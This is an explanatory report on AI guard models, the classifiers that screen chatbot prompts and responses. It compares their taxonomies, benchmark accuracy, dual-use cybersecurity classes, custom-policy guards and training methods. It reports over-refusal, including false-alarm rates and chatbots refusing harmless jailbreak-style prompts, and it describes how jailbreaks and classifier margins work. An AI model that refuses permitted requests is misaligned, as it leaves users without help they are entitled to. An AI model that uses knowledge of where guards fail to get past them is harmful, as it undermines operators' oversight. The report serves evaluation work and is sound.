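| Unethical acts | No category | Immoral/unethical | Unethical or unsafe actions | Unethical acts |

Categories with similar names can have quite different boundaries, so the same message can break one policy and comply with another. Three examples show this, going by the written definitions and not by tests of the guards:

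- A user wants swearwords to insult a neighbor. This falls under NVIDIA's profanity category and under Qwen3Guard's unethical acts, which include insults. Llama Guard has no category for it, because its hate category covers only attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion.
- A user writes in Hindi to ask for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence, an example on NVIDIA's hosted service. NVIDIA has a category for guns, and Qwen3Guard's violence category includes acquiring weapons. Llama Guard's definitions mention unlicensed firearms and weapons of mass destruction, so the answer could depend on whether the purchase would be legal.
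- A chatbot tells a user which shares to buy. Llama Guard's policy rules out specialized financial advice, and NVIDIA's has a category for unauthorized advice. Neither WildGuard nor Qwen3Guard has a category that clearly applies.

Tests on identical responses find the same kind of disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser collected five models' responses to 346 harmful questions and gave them to three guards. The overall shares flagged were fairly close, but the shares within some subjects were far apart:

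| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma's taxonomy probably explains much of the gap. Its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, and none is specifically about fraud. The version tested was also the smallest of the three guards, with 2 billion parameters, but a general lack of ability wouldn't explain why it flagged the most responses about chemical weapons. An operator who compared only the overall rates would miss that ShieldGemma passes nearly everything about fraud.

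Adding a category to a guard's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will catch more. Ghosh and colleagues found that including the nine finer categories improved their guard's safe-or-unsafe verdicts as well as its choice of category. But *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) replaced Llama Guard 4's whole list with one written for the benchmark, and its AUC barely changed, going from 0.913 to 0.928 on one test set and from 0.803 to 0.802 on another. AUC is the chance that a guard scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Llama Guard 4 may rely mainly on what it learned in training, which matters to companies that write their own policies. Categories are useful even when they don't change the verdict, because a product often has to tell the user why it blocked a message.

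### The grade between safe and unsafe

Two of these taxonomies have a place for uncertain content. Qwen3Guard has its "controversial" verdict, and NVIDIA lists "Needs Caution" among its unsafe categories.

NVIDIA's annotators could choose "Needs Caution" when they found a conversation ambiguous. Qwen's team had few examples that people had marked as controversial, so it produced its "Controversial" label mostly by machine. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split its training data in half and trained a stricter and a looser model on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and an item was marked controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks content near Qwen's boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the content that people argue about.

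An operator has to choose how to treat "Needs Caution", as with Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. NVIDIA released two versions of its first Aegis guard, a defensive one that treats "Needs Caution" as harmful and a permissive one that treats it as harmless. Han and colleagues put each in front of the same chatbot and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks. With the defensive version, the guarded chatbot answered 12.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 16.0% of the harmless ones. With the permissive version, it answered 32.7% of the harmful prompts and refused 3.6% of the harmless ones. Researchers comparing guards face the same choice, and *Iris Content Guard* (2026) evaluates Qwen3Guard both ways.

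### Checks beyond harmful speech

A jailbreak check covers how a user asks as well as what they ask for. In one of IBM's examples, a user asks the chatbot to diagnose a headache while playing a doctor who makes mean comments. The headache question is harmless, but Granite Guardian flags the attempt to change the chatbot's behavior. Jailbreaks are harder to identify than most risks. Padhi and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators about prompts, and jailbreaking had the lowest score, 0.725, compared with 0.863 for violence and 0.890 for sexual content. Llama Guard has no jailbreak category, and Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard, for that job.

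A personal data check can protect the person who wrote the message. For example, IBM shows a custom rule that flags a user for typing in their own social security number. That user has done nothing wrong, but the operator may want to remove the number before it reaches the main model or a log. Llama Guard's privacy category instead covers AI output that contains sensitive information about private individuals.

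Granite Guardian also checks the quality of answers. IBM includes a criterion for evasiveness, meaning a response that avoids the question without sufficient reason, so this guard can flag the overcautious refusals that a harm check passes. Three more criteria apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the product looks up documents and gives them to the main model along with the question:

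- Context relevance asks whether the documents bear on the question.
- Groundedness asks whether the documents support the response.
- Answer relevance asks whether the response addresses the question.

In IBM's example of a groundedness check, a document gives July 16, 1964 as the date Jonas Mekas first showed an Andy Warhol film, and December 24, 1922 as Mekas's date of birth. A chatbot gives the date of birth as the date of the first showing, and the guard flags the claim as unsupported. The guard checks the response only against the documents, so a response that repeats an error from a document passes.

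Some chatbots can also send commands, known as tool calls or function calls, to other software. In another of IBM's examples, a user wants the first 15 comments on a video. The tool takes the video's number in a field named "aweme_id", but the main model puts it in a field named "video_id", which doesn't exist. Granite Guardian compares the call with the tool's description and flags it. The mistake could make the tool fail or return the wrong video's comments, though it isn't harmful content. The model library Ollama lists the same check for the current version, Granite Guardian 4.1.

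Images make classification harder because a harmless photo and a harmless sentence can be harmful together. "How do I get in without a key?" may be harmless beside a photo of the user's own car but not beside one of a neighbor's front door. Llama Guard 4 classifies text and images together, and Meta warns that it isn't designed to classify images alone and doesn't support AI-generated images. NVIDIA's current guard gives one verdict for the prompt with its image and another for the response. NVIDIA measured false alarms on three ordinary image-question benchmarks, assuming that everything in them was safe. The guard flagged 0.1% of the items in a set of diagrams, 2.3% in a set of exam-style questions and 5.8% in a set of scanned documents, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on what users upload.

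### Why dual-use requests resist a yes-or-no label

A dual-use request is one that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester may need the same help from a chatbot as a criminal does. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission, and a guard that reads only the conversation can't verify either.

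Suppose 95 testers and 5 criminals send the same message. Blocking it causes 95 false alarms, and allowing it causes 5 misses. Even a perfect analysis of the text could not separate the two groups, so the operator has to decide which error to accept.

Anthropic has published how it makes that decision for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn and then released again. It sorts requests into four classes:

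| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Security testing that imitates an attack, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
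| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing how malware works | Allow |

The class depends on more than the topic. Writing malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it prohibits these techniques because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

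Some boundaries also depend on what other AI models can do. Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and as low-risk if they could. The same request could therefore become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. A guard that learned the old boundary from labelled examples would then need an update.

A request in any of the four classes either triggers the classifier or doesn't. Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifier also triggers on some requests that are probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder for a harmful request to pass as harmless. The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, so the classifier blocks many requests in that class even though Anthropic doesn't consider it highly concerning.

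A wider margin reduces misses but causes more false alarms, as lowering a threshold does. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A user whose harmless question is blocked can't tell whether the classifier misread it or Anthropic deliberately set the margin wide enough to block it.

The margin can also shrink after release. Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology classifier so that it triggers on many fewer benign requests. It still blocks clearly harmful content and dual-use biology, plus a narrower margin of very likely benign requests.

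## Which risks depend on the application, and do guards cover them?

Whether a message is a violation can depend on what the product is for and who uses it, facts the operator usually knows.

Suppose someone asks, "What's the most paracetamol a 12-year-old can take in a day?" In a hospital's tool for nurses, the main model should answer with the figure from the hospital's guidelines. In a children's tutoring app, the person asking may be the 12-year-old, so the operator may want the tutor to give no figure, tell the child to ask an adult, and explain how to get urgent help if the child has already taken too much. A bank's assistant has no reason to give medical advice, though the bank may still want it to mention emergency help.

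If the main model gives the same correct figure in all three products, it does its job in the hospital but breaks the policy in the other two. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives Llama Guard's definition of specialized advice as "Responses that contain specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". A guard that applies this literally raises a false alarm in the hospital. Switching the category off fixes that, but the same setting would let the answer through in the tutor and the bank. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help either, because a guard that receives only the conversation gives identical text an identical score, so its input must also identify the product.

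### Risks outside the standard categories

The table sorts the main application-specific risks and compares them with the taxonomies in the previous section. The examples are invented, except for the refund.

| Risk | Example | Do standard taxonomies cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized professional advice | A shop's chatbot interprets a blood test | Some do, but they ignore whether the product is meant to give advice |
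| Sector rules | A broker's chatbot helps a client trade on inside information | Partly, as fraud or other crime |
| Company rules | An airline's chatbot offers a refund that isn't due | No |
| Off-topic use | A bank's assistant writes a school essay | No |
| Users who are children or in crisis | A child mentions that an adult hurts her | Self-harm yes, harm by others no |
| Confidential data | A staff assistant reveals an unannounced merger | Personal data usually, company secrets less often |
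| Local law | A chatbot breaks a rule that exists in only one country | Only where the rule matches a general category |

A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how different business risks are from the usual harm categories. Its examples of company rules include offering no discounts and authorizing returns only for orders from the last 60 days. A guard can check the 60-day rule only if someone mentions the order date in the conversation or the product supplies it.

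Some operators need looser rules than the standard ones. Hoover and colleagues mention a medical product that blocks sexual content but must allow discussion of anatomy, and a chatbot that must be allowed to discuss violence in the news articles it retrieves.

### Testing guards against sector rules

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU AI Act. They built an AI agent that looked for published policies in each domain and worked through each document from its table of contents. GPT-4o then extracted over 1,000 specific rules from more than 150 policies and grouped them into risk categories. The finance rules came from five sources, including the US Treasury's 2024 review of AI in financial services and a 2025 report by FINRA,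 which oversees American brokers.

Language models with little or no safety training wrote examples that break each rule. A model then rewrote each example into a harmless version that stays on the same topic but complies with the rule. For instance, one example might ask how to hide where a payment came from, and the harmless version might ask how banks detect such payments. A guard that reacts only to the topic will flag both questions.

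These are the results for single requests based on the Treasury document:

| Guard | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.5% | 4.2% | 0.930 |
| WildGuard | 79.1% | 0.2% | 0.882 |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 79.1% | 0.2% | 0.882 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail | 59.3% | 12.1% | 0.692 |
| *A guard that flags everything* | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
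| Llama Guard 2 | 82.3% | 68.6% | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.6% | 46.7% | 0.571 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 2.1% | 0% | 0.041 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Llama Guard 2 caught more harmful items than LLM Guard did, but it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless ones. Its F1 is slightly below the 0.667 that a guard would score by flagging everything, since half the items are harmful. Llama Guard 4 flagged 59% of the harmful items and 47% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts are of little use to a bank for identifying which requests broke a rule.

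Azure probably scored zero because none of its four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) concerns money. A bank could reasonably use Azure to catch abuse, but it would need something else to enforce its finance rules.

A guard that does little better than guessing can also get a competitive F1 score. Kang and colleagues conclude that smaller guards aren't always worse, partly because the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423). But on the Treasury items, the smaller model flagged 46% of the harmful requests and 43% of the harmless ones. Flagging 45% of a balanced test set at random gives an F1 of about 0.47, so the smaller model's score is weak evidence that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

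The share of harmful items caught also varies widely between domains:

| Guard | Finance (all five sources) | Law | Education | EU AI Act | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86% | 74% | 84% | 79% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 64% | 65% | 73% | 50% | 86% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 56% | 52% | 58% | 33% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 66% | 23% | 4% | 29% | 76% |
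| ShieldGemma (9B) | 1% | 2% | 13% | 11% | 23% | 52% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

False alarms vary just as much. Across the five finance sources, Granite Guardian's 3-billion version flagged 2% to 6% of harmless requests, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 38% to 56%. On items based on YouTube's rules, Granite Guardian flagged 56% of the harmless items and Llama Guard 4 flagged 14%. WildGuard, which had almost no false alarms in finance, flagged 43%. A guard with few false alarms in one domain may therefore have many in another.

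A guard's accuracy can also change when it sees an answer along with the request, so an operator that plans to check answers needs test results for answers. When Kang and colleagues added a main model's answers to Treasury requests, Granite Guardian's recall fell from 88% to 9%, while WildGuard's fell from 74% to 70%. These figures exclude requests that the main model refused. In code generation and cybersecurity, however, most guards did better on conversations than on single messages.

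POLY-GUARD's items are synthetic, and its harmless twins are deliberately difficult, so these false-alarm rates probably overstate what an operator would see in ordinary traffic. Most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. It has no medical domain, so the hospital in the opening example can't use it to choose a guard. Some of the guards tested now have newer versions. The results are most useful for showing how much a guard's performance depends on the domain.

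### Products that children use

Several tests in 2026 have focused on child safety. Egal and Taskin describe a child who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Neither her request nor an answer about volcanoes is harmful, so a guard that judges each message by the standard categories could pass the whole conversation.

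To see whether any taxonomy covers such a case, Egal and Taskin collected 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, child-safety tests and usage policies. Of the 144 definitions they could classify by what is being judged, 104 concern what the model writes, 25 what the user intends, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a user who reports harm by another person. Child abuse appears often, but as content to block or as something the user wants to do. Among the audited classifiers that run in live products, only OpenAI's self-harm category covers the user's own safety.

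In August 2026 Egal and Taskin also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots. They scored each answer from 0, for ignoring the disclosure, to 3, for asking the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. None of the 30 answers scored 3. All six chatbots recognized the harm when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, but they mostly did worse when a child mentioned her own situation in passing. Five messages are too few to rank the chatbots, and the test covered whole products, so it can't show what a guard contributed.

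Adding a category for disclosures of abuse wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive guard would flag many ordinary complaints. Even a correct flag could do harm if the product blocks the message as it does other flagged messages, because the child would have told someone and been turned away. Notifying a parent is also risky, because the parent may be the abuser. An operator would have to decide what should happen after a flag before deciding how sensitive the guard should be.

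The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, lists harmless uses that the model's developers tested, including disclosures of sexual abuse and parents' questions about recognizing grooming. It also notes that regulation limits how far anyone can test for child-safety harms.

Real incidents also suggest that blocking harmful requests isn't enough. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children. In one group of 447 incidents, the most common failure was behavior that broke the norms of its setting (138 incidents), ahead of malicious use (100). The study recommends a child-specific assessment before developers deploy a system in places such as schools.

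At least one guard, KIDGuardLlama, targets this area. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) introduces it as a small model that rates how suitable an answer is for a child. Its developers trained it to imitate the ratings of a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It gave exactly the same rating as the larger model 80% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but these figures don't measure how often it agrees with people. *CAREBench* (2026) tests main models rather than guards, checking whether they refuse, calm or redirect a risky conversation at its first message.

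### Guards that read the operator's own policy

No fixed taxonomy can contain every operator's rules, so some guards take a policy that the operator supplies with each request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy in the system message. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool that adds an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria, such as IBM's rule about users who enter their own social security number. ShieldGemma's input includes a written guideline for the harm in question. DynaGuard, built by Hoover and colleagues, takes a list of rules and a conversation, and can give a verdict immediately or reason first.

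A policy for the children's tutor might read as follows:

> Rule: The tutor must not tell a user how much medicine to take or give.
>
> Definitions: "Medicine" includes prescription drugs, tablets from a shop, and vitamins. "How much" includes a number of tablets, a daily maximum, and the time between doses.
>
> Exceptions: The tutor may explain what a medicine does, help with a school exercise that uses invented doses, and tell a user to contact an adult, a pharmacist or emergency services.
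>
> Violation: "You can have another one in four hours."
>
> Allowed: "Please ask an adult before you take any medicine."
>
> Allowed: "If one spoon holds 5 ml, four spoons hold 20 ml."

Without the definition of "how much", a guard might pass the first example because it doesn't state a number of tablets. It might also flag the arithmetic if the policy had no exception for exercises. The hospital would need a different policy, perhaps one requiring every dose to match the hospital's guidelines, and the guard would need those guidelines to check the doses.

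A guard can take a new policy as input and still classify content by what it learned in training, as Llama Guard 4 seemed to do when given a new list of categories. *LPG* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma as unable to adapt to custom policies, even though both take their rules as text.

*LPG* also describes a way to check whether a guard follows the policy it is given. For 30% of the harmful examples, it deletes every rule the example breaks, keeps the other rules, and changes the correct verdict to "safe". A guard that follows the policy will then answer "safe", while one that relies on its training will still answer "unsafe". The hospital could delete a rule against medical advice and check whether its guard stops flagging doses. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images, pairing one picture with policies that require opposite verdicts.

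Developers can also train guards for this skill. *SingGuard* (2026) edits a policy by adding an exemption or widening a rule, then relabels the same content under the edited version. The training data then pairs the same content with different correct verdicts, so the guard can't learn the verdict from the content alone.

Hoover and colleagues tested guards on rules that DynaGuard hadn't seen in training. Their test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, each with its own policy, and the guard has to decide whether the chatbot broke any of the rules. The table compares F1 scores on DynaBench with averages over six ordinary safety tests:

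| Model | Ordinary safety tests | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8B) | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B), a general model | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

Llama Guard 3 received the rules as a custom category called "Policy Violations", so it had the information it needed. WildGuard did almost as well as DynaGuard on ordinary safety tests but far worse on DynaBench. The general models, which were not trained as guards, beat every older guard in the table on the custom rules.

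The cause seems to be that learning to recognize standard harms does little to teach a guard to follow unfamiliar rules. Hoover and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different data. A copy trained only on standard safety data scored 33.3 on DynaBench, while one trained only on conversations with varied policies scored 75.4. On WildGuard's test of ordinary harms, the first copy scored 79.6 and the second 68.0. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data gave scores in between.

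DynaBench is a demanding test, with a median of 10 rules per policy and a maximum of 91. Some rules require counting, such as transferring a customer to a person only after the customer has said "representative" four times. A guard that uses the policy may still fail such an item because it can't count. The same team built DynaBench, DynaGuard and DynaGuard's training data, so the benchmark may favor DynaGuard, although no rule appears in both the training and test sets.

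OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a stricter test of the company's own guard. The guard received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

Despite these scores, the guard may judge most content correctly under any one policy. If a guard is right 86% of the time under each of five policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only 0.86⁵ = 47% of cases. Still, operators who want to put all their rules into one request should compare that with checking each rule separately, which may be more accurate but takes more computing power.

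OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy therefore seems best suited to rules that are new, change often, or have few examples. For a stable rule with serious consequences, an operator may do better to collect examples and train a classifier.

When a guard can explain which rule an answer broke, the product can ask the main model to fix the answer instead of blocking it. Hoover and colleagues tried this with a small model, Ministral-8B, on an instruction-following test. DynaGuard's explanations raised the model's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guards did not improve it. For a company rule about tone or refunds, a corrected answer is usually more useful to the customer than a refusal.

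### Local rules and other languages

A guard may handle a language well and still fail to apply the rules of the places where people speak it. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 17 laws, guidelines and other official documents from 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted the rules in their original languages, and the researchers generated the test items in those languages rather than translating them. The 13 language settings include Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and Canadian French.

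Each cell below gives the share of harmful items caught, followed by the share of harmless items flagged.

| Guard | Direct questions | Harder questions with local context | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard (7B), with the rule | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), with the rule | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
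| Llama Guard 4 | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |

The researchers trained BabelGuard, their own guard, on other data from the same project, so it is more informative to compare gpt-oss-safeguard with the guards that scored below it. Gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each item and those guards didn't, which probably explains much of its lead. Even so, it flagged 27% of the harmless direct questions and missed more than half of the harmful responses.

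Poor language skills are unlikely to be the main reason for Qwen3Guard's low scores. The same version had an F1 of 0.85 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test unrelated to POLY-GUARD. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes that test as about 29,000 prompt-and-response pairs in 17 languages, translated from English safety data. Qwen3Guard seems able to recognize familiar harms in many languages, but not violations of rules outside its own taxonomy.

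Part of the gap also arises because some of the rules Zhao and colleagues tested concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which a content guard isn't designed to judge. Five AI models labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time, so some of the guards' apparent errors may reflect disputed labels.

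A message's language can still cause errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes guards that treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger and so flag harmless messages in languages such as Hindi or Arabic. Prompts that mix languages may also be harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of only 0.56 for the same version of Qwen3Guard on a test of such prompts, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

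Few languages have enough labelled safety data to train a guard directly. *CREST* (2025) tries to cover 100 languages by grouping similar ones and training on 13 widely used languages, one or two from each group. This greatly reduces the training needed, but operators would still need to test the guard in their users' languages, because it can miss local slang or indirect ways of raising a subject even in a language similar to one it was trained on.

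A vendor's language scores may also measure something other than guard performance. OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from a general knowledge test in a chat setting. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. The gap is a reason to expect weaker judgment in Yoruba, but OpenAI notes that the test doesn't directly assess how well the guard applies a policy.

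Some main models are easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found this in 22 of the 61 model configurations it compared across 10 languages. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme results, so a translated test can partly measure translation quality.

Testing with translated messages is a particular problem for the children's tutor. Egal and Taskin point out that Arabic-speaking children may use a dialect, switch between Arabic and English, or type Arabic in Latin letters, and may refer to sensitive subjects only indirectly. The tutor's operator could get good results on test messages translated into standard Arabic and still not know whether the guard can correctly classify what these children write.

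## How is a guard model trained and run?

Most developers make a guard by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on prompts and responses labeled with the correct verdict. Good training examples are harder to get than the computing power, which can be modest. Meta fine-tuned the first Llama Guard on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### Conversations that people label

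Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard's training set from conversations that Anthropic published for research on harmlessness. They kept only the first message of each conversation and had one of Meta's models write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose job is to attack the company's models to find weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and response separately as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. Of the 13,997 prompts, 7,228 were safe and only 89 concerned self-harm, an imbalance that can affect which errors a guard makes.

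Ghosh and colleagues had 12 annotators produce 86,736 labels for NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, with at least three per item. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time, so many of the "correct" verdicts in the training data are judgment calls.

Aegis 2.0 also had too few safe answers to harmful prompts, because Mistral-7B-v0.1, the model that wrote most of its responses, complied with many harmful requests. A guard trained only on those responses could learn to treat every answer to a harmful prompt as harmful, and would then flag refusals. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had a second model, Gemma 2 27B, write 5,200 safe responses of several kinds. For example, a model asked how to shoplift might simply decline, explain what a conviction can lead to, or offer to help find a food bank. Adding these responses improved the guard noticeably.

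### Examples written from a policy

People can only label conversations that have been collected, and these may include few examples of rare harms. A developer can instead give a language model a written policy and have it write examples of what the policy forbids and allows, as Anthropic did for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a large version of this method. Its policy has 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words that harmful and legitimate messages share, and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for the harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. A model then writes pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. It imitates the length and tone of real messages, because synthetic prompts tend to be too tidy. Of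 the resulting 1,259,451 prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% are ordinary requests.

The twins differ between developers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* pairs, for example, "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This pair teaches the guard that "how to make" isn't a sign of danger, but the guard can still tell the two apart by the word "bomb" alone. HaloGuard's twins both contain the suspicious word, so the guard has to use the rest of the sentence.

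Qwen's team also had several Qwen models label much of its data by voting on each item. Their combined labels scored an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set, but the guard can still inherit errors that the models share.

A guard that classifies responses also needs training pairs made up of a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard trained without enough of them. In its first training set of 478,532 responses, about 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When the researchers tested it on such pairs, it handled only 13.9% of them correctly.

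Two attempts to fix this had side effects. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. Adding twins that came from two different models raised the score on matched pairs to 88% but raised the average F1 on six public tests by only 0.16 points, probably because the guard had learned to recognize each model's writing style.

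The version that worked used 106,043 new responses. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, and about half of the unsafe ones started harmlessly. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on this data, then averaged its parameters with those of the original. Average F1 on the six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The improvement may be smaller on new traffic, because they chose some of the new examples by studying the guard's errors on those tests.

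### Fine-tuning on the labels

Each of Llama Guard's training examples consists of the block of text that the guard will receive in use, followed by the correct verdict. The model predicts the verdict, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make the correct one more likely. The usual penalty for an example is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct verdict})$$

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 on an unsafe example, the penalty is 0.11. The penalty rises to 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Llama Guard's training took about 500 rounds of adjustment, roughly one pass through its training data. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 models partly to reduce the cost of running the guard.

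They also altered the examples to make the guard use the list of categories in its input. In some examples, they deleted categories that the conversation didn't violate, which left the verdict unchanged. In others, as in the *LPG* test, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorize which number meant which harm.

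Fine-tuning can also make a guard too cautious. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report that after ordinary fine-tuning, their guard classified 98% of harmful prompts correctly but only 69% of harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the guard produces several answers and training favors those that another model judges correct. With new datasets and a better balance of categories in this stage, accuracy rose to 95% on harmless prompts but fell to 86% on harmful ones. The average improved, but an operator that mainly wants to catch harmful prompts might prefer the earlier version.

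### From two tokens to a verdict

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For a guard such as Llama Guard, two logits matter: *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe". The following formula turns them into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + e^s}$$

Suppose *u* is 3 and *s* is 2. Then e³ is about 20.1 and e² is about 7.4, so the score is 20.1 / 27.5 = 0.73. The table shows this message and two others, with invented logits.

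| Message | *u* | *s* | p(unsafe) | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.05 | Safe | Safe |
| B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.35 | Safe | Unsafe |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Only the difference between the logits matters, because the formula is equivalent to

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-s)}}$$

A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags a message when *u* is higher than *s*, and a threshold of 0.3 also flags it when *u* is lower than *s* by up to 0.85.

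The two-token formula leaves out every token except "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.30 and all other tokens 0.10, Llama Guard's own score is 0.60, while the formula gives 0.67. The two scores are nearly equal for a well-trained guard, because it rarely starts with any other word. Either score matches the chance that the message is harmful only if the guard is well calibrated.

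A guard that writes the more likely of its two words is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. An operator that receives only the word can't change that threshold, so access to the score matters when choosing a guard.

Llama Guard can also give a score for each category. The operator puts a single category in the input, reads the score, and repeats this for the others. The operator could then set a lower threshold for self-harm than for financial advice, but scoring 14 categories takes 14 runs per message.

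### Verdicts as text and as scores

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so a longer verdict takes longer. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, timed four guards on the same graphics processor, an NVIDIA A100:

| Guard | Output | Delay, 64-token input | Delay, 1,024-token input | Inputs per second, in batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | A few words in a set format | 426 ms | 486 ms | 19 |
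| Qwen3Guard (4B) | A few words in a set format | 421 ms | 454 ms | 2.3 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | One token, yes or no | 85 ms | 314 ms | 19.6 |
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | Scores only | 26 ms | 73 ms | 253 |

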